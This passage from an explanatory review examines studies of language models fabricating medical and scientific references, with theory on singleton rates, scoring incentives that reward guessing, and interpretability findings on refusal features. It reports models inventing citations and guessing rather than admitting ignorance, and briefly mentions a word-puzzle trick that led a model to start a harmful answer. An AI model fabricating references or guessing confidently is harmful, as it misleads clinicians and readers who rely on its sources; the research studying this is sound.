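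The most common fault was again in the PMID, in 37% of references, followed by the title, in 31%. ChatGPT-5 often shortened titles or merged two similar ones. Only one student checked each reference, so some grading errors may have gone unnoticed. The chatbot could search the web throughout, but nobody recorded when it did.

Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three models with search switched off in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*. On 10 March 2026, they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for patients with brain injuries, strokes and similar conditions. The prompt told the models to rely on their training data, choose work from 2020 or later and not fabricate anything. Two specialists who didn't know which model had written each reference graded all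 300 on a four-step scale adapted from Aljamaan's score.

DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The rates of references with any error, however small, were 23%, 69% and 73%, respectively. The difference in fabrication between GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 could be due to chance, because fabricated references tend to cluster in the same answers.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was a fabrication found in print by the team behind the *Lancet* audit of 2.5 million papers. Several of the researchers worked on both studies. The 26 models came from eight developers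 and dated from March 2023 to May 2026.

Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Another 30.9% named a real paper with an identifier that led to it, and 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined to give a reference.

Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it also declined 52.1% of the requests. Among the requests it answered, the rate was 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom declined, fabricated 13.0%.

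The models found real papers more reliably than they described them. When the paper was real and the identifier worked, they gave the correct journal in 97.1% of cases and the correct year in 95.8%, but the correct author list in only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the co-authors were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result, with everything correct in 54.6% of its responses, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.5.

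### The studies compared

The rates in this table are for fabricated references as each study defined them, rounded to whole percentages. "Not reported" means the paper doesn't state whether the chatbot could search the web.

| Study | Model | Test date | Search | What counted as fabricated | References | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three researchers, 20 questions | ChatGPT-3.5 | Feb 2023 | Not reported | Not found in PubMed or on the journal's website | 59 | 69% |
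| Athaluri and colleagues | ChatGPT | Published Apr 2023 | Not reported | No working DOI and no trace online | 178 | 16% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5 | Apr 2023 | Not reported | Not found in three databases | 115 | 47% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-3.5; GPT-4; Bard | July 2023 versions | Not reported | Two of title, first author and year wrong | 139; 119; 104 | 40%; 29%; 91% |
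| Aljamaan and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5 | Published July 2024 | Not reported | Title misspelt, incomplete or non-existent | 100 | 82% |
| *Evaluating the reference accuracy of large language models in radiology* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Claude 3 Opus; three ChatGPT versions; Gemini 1.5 Pro | Dec 2024 | Not reported | Not found in three databases or on the web | 480 per model | 3%; 18%; 28–53%; 61% |
| Dhaimade and Henderson | Claude Sonnet 4.0; GPT-5.0 | Published May 2026 | Not reported | Fabricated, inaccessible or unrelated | 322; 328 and 262 | 6%; 32% and 52% |
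| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | Feb–Mar 2026 | Available, use not recorded | Non-existent, not in PubMed, or PMID without a study | 2,736 | 7% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | DeepSeek-V3; GPT-5.3; Grok-4 | Mar 2026 | Off | No match in any database or by DOI | 100 per model | 8%; 27%; 50% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models | Apr and July 2026 | Off | Title not found in four indexes | 24,518 responses | 55% (10–98% by model) |

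ChatGPT's fabrication rate was 69% in 2023 (first row) and 7% in 2026 (eighth row). The rate may well have fallen, but we can't tell by how much from these figures, because the two studies differ in almost everything besides the model.

Differences in definition alone can change the reported rate substantially. Bernstein and colleagues recorded 840 wrong titles but only 195 fabricated references. Topaz's team matched references by title, so some of the merged titles in the orthopaedic study might have counted as fabrications under their rule. The orthopaedic study counted real works missing from PubMed as fabricated, whereas Athaluri's team accepted websites. Under Chelli's rule, a real paper with the wrong first author and year is a hallucination, and *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* still used a version of that rule in 2026. In the dental study, a real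 article on the wrong subject also counts as one.

The task matters as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 80.8% of its radiology references completely right, whereas the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every field right in only 19.9% of its responses to Topaz's team. Poorer knowledge of the literature is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The radiologists asked open questions, so any four relevant papers would do. Topaz's team asked for one reference to fill a particular gap. Most of those gaps had previously held an invented reference, so a suitable paper may not always have existed. The team also required the authors to be in the right order.

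Small changes to a request can greatly affect how often a model invents references. GPT-5.0's fabrication rate in the dental exam rose from 32% to 52% when the model received all the questions together. In the papers it wrote for Bhattacharyya's team, ChatGPT-3.5 fabricated 66% of references when the theme was healthcare disparities and 34% when it was recent advances.

The same study found that 75% of references in lung medicine and 10% in immunology were invented, though these figures are based on only 12 and 10 references. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull but nine of ten on brain monitoring. Seifi and Seyfi ran each topic only once per model, and a second run might have given different results. In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) asked the same 25 questions about ear, nose and throat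 guidelines on three consecutive days. Depending on the version, ChatGPT named the relevant guideline on all three days for only 8% to 20% of the topics.

The rate of invented references also depends on what it is divided by. A model that declines often, like Claude Opus 4.8, looks better if refusals count as responses. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), librarians put two requests to six tools. Microsoft's Copilot invented 42% of its citations counting repeats, but 73% counting each distinct citation once, because it kept repeating the real ones. Models also differ in how many references they offer. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT supplied 152 and Claude 43.

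Search settings are the hardest difference to correct for, since most of the papers don't report them. Turning search on doesn't guarantee a low rate either. Kutluay and Kondil (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3 with search on, and 15 of its 45 references failed verification (*Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*).

Publication dates can also make results look more recent than they are. The librarians published their comparison in October 2026 but ran it in August and September 2024, when ChatGPT invented 125 of its 177 citations. None of the studies in the table tested a model released after May 2026.

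Comparisons within one study are safer because the questions and rules stay the same. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the shoulder reviews, but the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06 in a simple significance test on those counts). Topaz's data are stronger. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models. They got every field right in 31.8% of responses, compared with 14.9% overall. That suggests real progress, although Topaz and colleagues note that newer models may do better partly because their training data include more recent material. The 26 models also include several very small ones, which worsen the overall average.

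### What the invented references look like

Despite these differences, the invented references are very similar. In the 20-question test of February 2023, 56 of the 59 references named either people who had published on a related topic or a recognised organisation, and every title suited its question. When asked about haloperidol for intensive care patients with delirium, ChatGPT cited a nonexistent randomised, placebo-controlled trial of the drug in those patients. Of the 41 fabricated references, 29 named a well-known source and gave a year, volume and page numbers consistent with it, but those pages held other articles.

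*Artificial intelligence-based text generators in hepatology* also reports invented references. Hepatologists asked ChatGPT to summarise the literature on using a shunt called TIPS to treat hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure in people with liver disease. ChatGPT described two meta-analyses, from *Liver International* and *Hepatology*, that did not exist. The cited pages in those journals contain a study of a bile duct disease in Australia and an article on antibiotics in cirrhosis.

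Many invented references seem to combine details from real papers. Chelli's team show one beside two real papers with similar titles and authors, which it may have been based on. In another list, Bard gave five titles, four of which began with the same words about tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, and attributed all four to the journal *Arthroscopy*. Pastucha and colleagues noticed that wrong co-authors had often written other works cited on the same page. A reader who checks only whether the first author works in the field will therefore miss most of these errors.

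Some of ChatGPT-5's PMIDs were off by a single digit, some were entirely made up, and others led to a different article in the same journal. In Topaz's test, one model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and the heart with the PMID of a paper on orthodontics. Another attached an economics paper's identifier to a real title on immunotherapy.

A missing identifier is only a weak sign that a reference is fabricated. Seifi and Seyfi found that 54% of fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 26% of other references, but DeepSeek-V3 supplied one for all eight of its fabricated references. The paper also lists three fabricated references with a correct identifier, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of a fabricated reference as one that matches no publication.

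Models rarely invent the same references as each other. Topaz's team took 50 passages that had contained a fabricated reference in print and compared the models' new titles with the fabricated ones. The average similarity was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched. A list of known fake references would therefore catch few new ones.

Some invented references come with invented results. In *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, a study of migraine prevention, ChatGPT cited a placebo-controlled trial of the antidepressant clomipramine, supposedly published in *Cephalalgia* in 2000. Its answer described a 16-week trial of 39 patients in which the drug significantly reduced the frequency and severity of migraines. The paper did not exist. The DOI led to an unrelated website, and the PMID led to an article that wasn't about headache.

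Invented references can also appear in drafts of treatment guidelines. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers had GPT and Gemini draft updates to a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. They found 12 completely fabricated studies in GPT's drafts. In another 15 places, GPT had taken the wrong data from a study, an error that checking the reference list alone would not reveal.

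## How training leaves a model with fragments of references

The real names, journals and numbers in invented references come from training, which makes a model more likely to repeat sequences of tokens from its training text but doesn't store references as records. Some parts of a reference appear in that text far more often than others.

### Rebuilding a reference from memory

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot without search for a trial of aspirin in healthy older people. The question makes certain title words likely, because papers, abstracts and news stories on the subject use the same vocabulary. The chatbot might begin with "Effect of Aspirin on", which is how all three ASPREE papers' titles begin. "Disability-free Survival", "All-Cause Mortality" and "Cardiovascular Events and Bleeding" each continue a real title, but many other medical phrases also fit the grammar and the subject. If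 the chatbot picks one of these other phrases, the title belongs to no paper.

The title makes some author names and journals more likely than others, such as McNeil and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Many medical reference styles put the authors first, in which case the model predicts the names from the topic alone, then the title from the topic and the names. For the page numbers and the PMID, the model often has only the format to go on, so it writes digits of the right kind and length.

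A model adds names, a journal and digits to a false title as readily as to a real one, because both contain the same cues. This can produce fabricated references like those Seifi and Seyfi found in neurocritical care. Many were structurally complete, and nobody could tell them from real ones without searching databases.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) traces parts of one invented reference to real sources. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked to suggest recent papers on RFM analysis, which companies use to rank customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It suggested a nonexistent paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, in volume 12, issue 1 of a marketing journal, pages 1–10. Niimi found two of the surnames in one real study, the opening "RFM and CLV:" in the title of another,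 and the journal in a third source. The rest of the title and the volume, issue and page numbers were made up.

### Why a PMID is harder to recall than a title

The title of a well-known paper appears in many places, including other articles' reference lists, the authors' CVs and news reports. Its PMID appears in PubMed and some reference lists but in few other places, so the training data contains the title far more often than the number.

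Titles also follow patterns. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* contrasts spelling with a pet's birthday. Spelling is consistent, so larger models stop making mistakes in it, but no pattern predicts a particular pet's birthday. After "Effect of Aspirin on Disability-free", anyone who has read enough medical English can easily guess "Survival", but the first three digits of a PMID give no similar clue to the other five.

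A small error also matters more in a number than in a title, because a title with one wrong word usually still leads to the paper. Suppose a model handles a PMID as three tokens and has learned it well enough to give each correct token a probability of 0.6. It then writes the whole number correctly only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22% of the time, and nearly every wrong number leads to a different record. In line with this, the GPT models in the shoulder study by Chelli and colleagues got far more titles right than DOIs.

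### The singleton rate

A model that writes one token at a time can begin a title that no real paper completes. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued that a program that produced entire references at once would face the same statistical problem, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next token. They allowed that limits on computation may still make the token-by-token method a factor in real models. They then asked how often a model would state falsehoods even if its training text contained none.

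Their answer concerns only arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. A model can get systematic facts, such as 17 < 252,395, right by learning the rule. A PMID is close to an arbitrary fact, though its size gives a rough clue to the paper's date.

The argument starts from a way of estimating how much a body of text leaves out. Imagine a tiny training text that mentions the PMIDs of four papers ten times in all: paper A five times, B three times, C and D once each. C and D are singletons, facts that occur exactly once. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of mentions, which is 2/10, or 20%. (Half of the four papers are singletons, but the rate counts mentions, not papers.)

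If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that it is the only mention of C or D, and that paper disappears from the text. By the same logic, an eleventh mention would have roughly a 20% chance of referring to a paper not yet in the text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if the probability it gives each kind of statement matches how often such statements occur in real text. If a calibrated model were trained on the tiny text, about 20% of its output would have to be about papers it has never seen. The text doesn't contain their PMIDs, and wrong numbers vastly outnumber right ones, so nearly all of that 20% would be false. The singletons only indicate how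 much is missing from the text, and the errors need not fall on the singletons themselves, which a model might memorise.

### The lower bound on errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). In the 2025 version, a question is a singleton if it appears exactly once among the N training examples with a real answer. If S is the set of singletons, the singleton rate is sr = |S| / N, and with a probability of at least 99%

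err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The terms are as follows:

- *err* is the chance that the model answers wrongly when the questions come in the same mix as in training.
- *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, taking the question that has the fewest.
- The term with N allows for luck in which examples ended up in the training text, and it shrinks as the text grows.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. δ is the gap between how often the model produces such answers and how often they occur in the source of the training text.

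Ordinary training tends to make δ small. If the model produced those answers too often or too rarely, the training program could lower the average penalty by scaling their probabilities down or up, and it keeps adjusting the weights until such scaling no longer lowers the penalty.

The bound also assumes that each question has only one correct answer besides "I don't know", and that this answer can be written in only one way. The correct answer is drawn at random from equally likely options, independently of all other questions. The bound further assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text does, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to make models do worse than the bound, because models repeat falsehoods they have trained on.

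Here is an example with invented figures. A training text contains 100 million examples that pair an article with its PMID, and 20 million of them concern articles that appear only once, so sr = 0.20. PubMed has more than 40 million records, which makes 2/E about 0.00000005, small enough to ignore. The third term is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.015. If δ is 0.02, then

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.015 − 0.02 = 0.165

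and the model gets at least 16.5% of PMIDs wrong. With 1 million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 6%. With 10,000 examples the right-hand side is negative, so the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can come close to the singleton rate from the other side. In the first case, there is a training method that almost certainly keeps errors to 20.1% or less.

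In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucinations rose roughly in a straight line, starting from about zero, with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved hallucinations in some cases but made the model less well calibrated.

### What the bound leaves out

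The theory does not explain invented titles very well, as Kalai and Vempala first pointed out. Authors and publishers want readers to find their papers, so most titles should appear many times in training text. Even a paper that nobody cites is usually listed on its authors' CVs, on a university page and in several indexes. Few titles should therefore be singletons, and there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles". Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause. A model may have far more weights than there are articles, but those weights must also encode everything else it has learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats such shortcomings separately, under the heading of poor models, with a bound that depends on how well the best model of that type could do.

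The singleton argument probably fits PMIDs better than titles, because fewer texts repeat PMIDs. Neither paper counts PMIDs in real training text, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The bound also applies in practice only to base models, those fresh from next-token training. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never make a mistake, and neither would one that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and declined all others. Both programs still satisfy the bound, because they are so badly calibrated that δ cancels the singleton rate. Developers train base models further before release, which can also worsen calibration. OpenAI's own charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before this stage and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues blame the guessing that remains after this training on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

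Search also changes the problem because it can put a source text in the model's input. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors that the model could detect by comparing its answer with that text.

The theory also simplifies by treating any answer that contains a falsehood as an error, so a reference list of ten real papers with one wrong page number counts the same as a list of ten invented ones.

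Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that the first of two versions of Kalai and Vempala's original bound doesn't rule out the possibility that more data alone could end hallucination. This version assumes only that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It contains a correction that grows with the amount of training text, so it guarantees nothing when the text is large enough. The second version avoids this problem, but it also assumes that all unseen statements can be expected to occur equally often.

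Das and Srivastava closed the gap without that assumption. Their proof uses what they call innovation, the probability that a model produces statements outside its training data. In this framework, hallucination requires innovation, and a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate. To avoid false statements, a model would therefore have to stop producing anything it had not seen in training, and giving up calibration would not be enough. It could write only references it had seen whole, never joining one reference's authors to another's title.

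They also show how limited the framework's definition of truth is. A fact is whatever the source of the training text might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it gave a correct reference that appears nowhere in Wikipedia.

### Citation counts and accuracy

If models memorize references through repetition, they should do better with papers that many others cite. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1, through OpenAI's programming interface and without search, to suggest five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. The model was told to use a fixed format and leave blank any field it was unsure of. Of the 100 records, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had wrong details, and 17 matched no paper at all.

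Records in the half with more citations scored higher for accuracy than those in the other half. That comparison partly builds in its own result, since an invented paper has no citations. A better test leaves the inventions out. For 81 records of real papers, Niimi had software rate the similarity of the generated reference to the true one, with 1 for an exact match. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count:

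similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

By this formula, a paper with 100 citations scores about 0.53, one with 1,000 scores 0.74 and one with 10,000 scores 0.94, so each tenfold increase adds about 0.2. The citation count accounts for 56% of the variation in the scores. The scale is lenient, however. One record scored 0.80 although its co-authors, venue, volume and pages were all wrong.

Niimi also reports two thresholds. The first, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores, where the model begins to shift from making up details to recalling them. The second, 1,248 citations, is the count for the least-cited paper in a cluster of nearly perfect records. Niimi describes papers above that level as functionally memorised, but this is too strong because there are exceptions. A paper on retrieval-augmented generation had 12,218 citations, yet GPT-4.1 dated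 it 2023 instead of 2020 and attributed it to a journal instead of a conference.

GPT-4.1 made a mistake even with a still better-known paper. Ian Goodfellow and others published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and several other people have written surveys on the subject. GPT-4.1 produced "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and listed Goodfellow's team as the authors. Niimi calls this interference between similar memories. A model could easily make the same mistake with the three ASPREE papers, which have nearly identical titles and overlapping authors.

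Niimi checked seven details separately in the 68 partly correct records. The middle column shows how closely each detail's accuracy was linked to the citation count, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

| Detail | Link with citations (r) | How accuracy changes as citations increase |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Rises steadily from fairly low counts |
| First author | 0.50 | Rises steadily from fairly low counts |
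| Co-authors | 0.57 | Near zero until about 1,000 citations, then rises |
| Journal or conference | 0.37 | Near zero until about 1,000 citations, then rises |
| Pages | 0.31 | Rises weakly and unevenly |
| Volume | 0.25 | Rises weakly and unevenly |
| Year | 0.04 | No link |

The order makes sense, since people who mention a paper in passing give its title or first author and seldom its volume. The result for the year is odd. Niimi's explanation is that the model picks a year from the period when the topic was most active instead of recalling the real one. A simpler reason may be that the prompt was for recent papers and its template used 2023 as the sample year. All four faulty records that Niimi shows as typical errors are dated 2023, and none of the real papers came out that year.

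A hundred records from one model in one field aren't enough to establish where the thresholds lie, especially for medicine. The median citation count in the sample was 818, whereas articles published in the journal *PLoS One* in 2021 had a median of 10 by late 2025. Niimi also counted citations in October 2025, 16 months after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so its training data included fewer citations than the thresholds suggest.

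### Naming the journal when the title is given

Thelwall, in *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, tested the later steps of the reconstruction on a much larger scale. ChatGPT 4o-mini, without search, received the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and had to name each article's journal, year, first author's institution and number of citations. The articles covered many fields, and most came from eight large journals. The larger ChatGPT 4.1, also without search, did the same task for the two groups that matter most for the effect of repetition: 951 uncited articles and 979 of the year's most cited articles, which had a median of 784 citations.

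| Correct answers | 4o-mini, uncited | 4o-mini, highly cited | 4.1, uncited | 4.1, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 2.7% | 32.6% | 6.4% | 56.8% |
| Institution | 6.7% | 13.6% | 8.0% | 18.5% |
| Year | 29.8% | 48.4% | 21.5% | 57.0% |

Thelwall thinks the first row shows a large jump because every article citing a paper repeats the journal's name but not the authors' institutions. Five smaller models with downloadable weights showed the same gap. They got the journal right for 24% to 40% of highly cited articles and under 3% of uncited ones. Accuracy on the year also rose with citations, which is another reason to doubt that models never learn the year.

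Part of the gap may come from good guessing. Highly cited articles tend to appear in famous journals, and 4o-mini's most frequent answer for these articles was *Nature*. For uncited articles, ChatGPT 4.1 named the *Pakistan Journal of Medical Sciences* 49 times. When 4o-mini could not supply the institution, it often wrote "University of XYZ".

The link with citations also breaks down within single journals. In the *Chemical Engineering Journal*, 4o-mini did worse on the more cited articles. The most cited, with 448 citations, is about using the blood pressure drug losartan to protect steel from acid. The model gave its journal as the *Journal of Hazardous Materials*, its year as 2023 and its citation count as zero. Overall, 4o-mini recognised 41.7% of articles from *Physical Review B* but only 0.3% of those from *Energies*, although both groups had a median of nine citations. The journal's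 name and subject evidently matter a good deal. Thelwall concludes that models learn patterns that go with an article's words, rather than storing the article as a single item with a journal, date and authors attached.

The wording of the request also matters. Thelwall's prompt told the models to "guess" the details. ChatGPT left many fields blank in a pilot test where the prompt said "report" instead.

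### Well-known and lesser-known disorders

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether a model invents more references on less-researched topics. In June 2025, they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 references to peer-reviewed work, preferably from the past ten years. The reviews covered three mental disorders. Major depressive disorder is the best known and most studied, binge eating disorder comes next, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, is the least known. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered only digital treatments, such as apps and online therapy.

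The researchers searched for each reference in Google Scholar, PubMed and other databases, and then in the journal issue itself. They counted a reference as real if they found a publication that closely matched its title and authors. Of the 176 references, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated.

| Fabricated references | General overview | Digital treatments | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
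| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 35 of 176 (20%) |

The model invented references at a clearly lower rate for depression than for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, whose rates were similar. Narrowing the topic from a general overview to digital treatments made a significant difference only for binge eating disorder. Scarcity of research alone does not explain these rates. Depression has more than 100 trials of digital treatments, binge eating disorder about a dozen and body dysmorphic disorder fewer still. Yet the review of digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder had a lower rate than the general overview of that disorder. It also had only 17 references, fewer than the prompt required, which may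 have reduced the number of invented ones.

Of the 141 real references, 64 (45%) had at least one wrong detail. Errors were again more common for the least known disorder, where only 10 of 34 real references were free of them, compared with 41 of 64 for depression. The author list and the journal were each wrong in 15% of references, the title in 16%, the year in 23%, the volume and pages in 30% each, and the DOI in 38%. This order is close to Niimi's, although GPT-4o got co-authors and journals right more often than Niimi's results would suggest.

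(The abstract's conclusion that nearly two-thirds of the references were fabricated or inaccurate is too high. The correct figure is 99 of 176, or 56%. The discussion section swaps the numbers of accurate and faulty references, and the higher share seems to come from that slip.)

Of the 33 DOIs in the fabricated references, 12 did not work and 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. Pure guesses would seldom have matched a registered DOI, so GPT-4o was probably putting fragments of real references, namely their DOIs or close variants, into fabricated ones.

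The test was small, and GPT-4o wrote each review only once, so a second run might have given different rates. References in the same review are not independent, so the significance tests probably make the differences look more certain than they are. Linardon and colleagues don't report whether the model could search the web. They also used public familiarity and the volume of research as stand-ins for what was in the training data. They suspect that lesser-known topics suffer from a shortage of both research and good public-domain text, but they didn't vary either of these, or the papers' open-access status, separately.

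## Why the model gives a reference instead of saying it has none

A model that lacks a reference could answer that it has none instead of inventing one. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which dates from 2001. Instead of answering "I don't know", each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007).

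However, models can decline. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests, while the 26 models as a group declined hardly any. A difference this large probably depends more on how developers train their models than on how many papers each model has learned.

### Why guessing pays on a test

The training that follows next-token prediction removes some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives because developers tune and select models by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

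Suppose a test asks for the reference to a particular trial, and the model's best candidate has a 20% chance of being right. If the model gives that reference, its expected score is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

while "I don't know" scores 0. The guess would still be the better choice if its chance of being right were only 1%. Under this rule guessing can never lose, whatever the question.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs one point. The expected score of the same guess is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and an error costs L points, answering beats abstaining when

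p − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess with a 20% chance | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty that goes with 75% as 2, but its own formula makes it 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests from popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading scale may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

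OpenAI's own models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. According to Kalai and colleagues in *Nature*, o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

The arithmetic is correct, but it describes an incentive and doesn't measure how many invented references result from it. The ten tests cover subjects such as mathematics and software repair, so the incentive can explain invented medical references only if a habit of guessing learned on those tests carries over to medicine. Not every developer follows the incentive, as Claude Opus 4.8's refusals show.

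Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When a wrong answer lost one point, stating the rule raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22, but Gemini's only from 0.43 to 0.46. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, the score for always answering "I don't know".

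### When a familiar name switches off the refusal

Anthropic's researchers looked for the point inside a model where it either declines or answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, handled individual questions. The method breaks the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept such as "Texas" or "sport".

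One group of features pushes the model towards replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot...". These "can't answer" features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Other features, which respond to people and topics the model has learned about, suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, these "known" features were active, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and the model replied "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, the "can't answer" features stayed active and the model apologised.

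The researchers then directly strengthened the "known" features in the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can fail with references. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". It is a famous deep learning paper, but Karpathy didn't write it. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. Some of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper here too. Recognising the name seems to have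 been enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper by Karpathy.

This might help explain why invented medical papers are so often attributed to real experts, but nobody has tested it on medical references. A question about a well-studied drug could activate "known" features for the topic and switch off the refusal, even if the model has learned no paper that answers the question. But the Karpathy question included the researcher's name, whereas in most of the medical tests the user gave only a topic and the model added the expert. In those cases, familiarity with the topic could explain why the model answered, but it would have chosen the name based on word patterns learned in training.

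The idea is at least compatible with Linardon and colleagues' finding of more invented references for binge eating disorder than for depression. Binge eating disorder may be familiar enough to stop the model from refusing, but have too few well-known papers to fill a list.

Once a model begins a reference, it may also have few chances to stop. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues used a word puzzle to trick Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to answer a harmful request. It usually carried on to the end of the clause or sentence, and refused when a new sentence began. A reference has no such break between the first author and the last page number, though the researchers didn't study references in this experiment.

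These findings come from a few selected examples in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features by large amounts to get an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question. They therefore think they have found only part of the mechanism.

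### Signals for the known and the unknown

Smaller models that anyone can download contain similar signals. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

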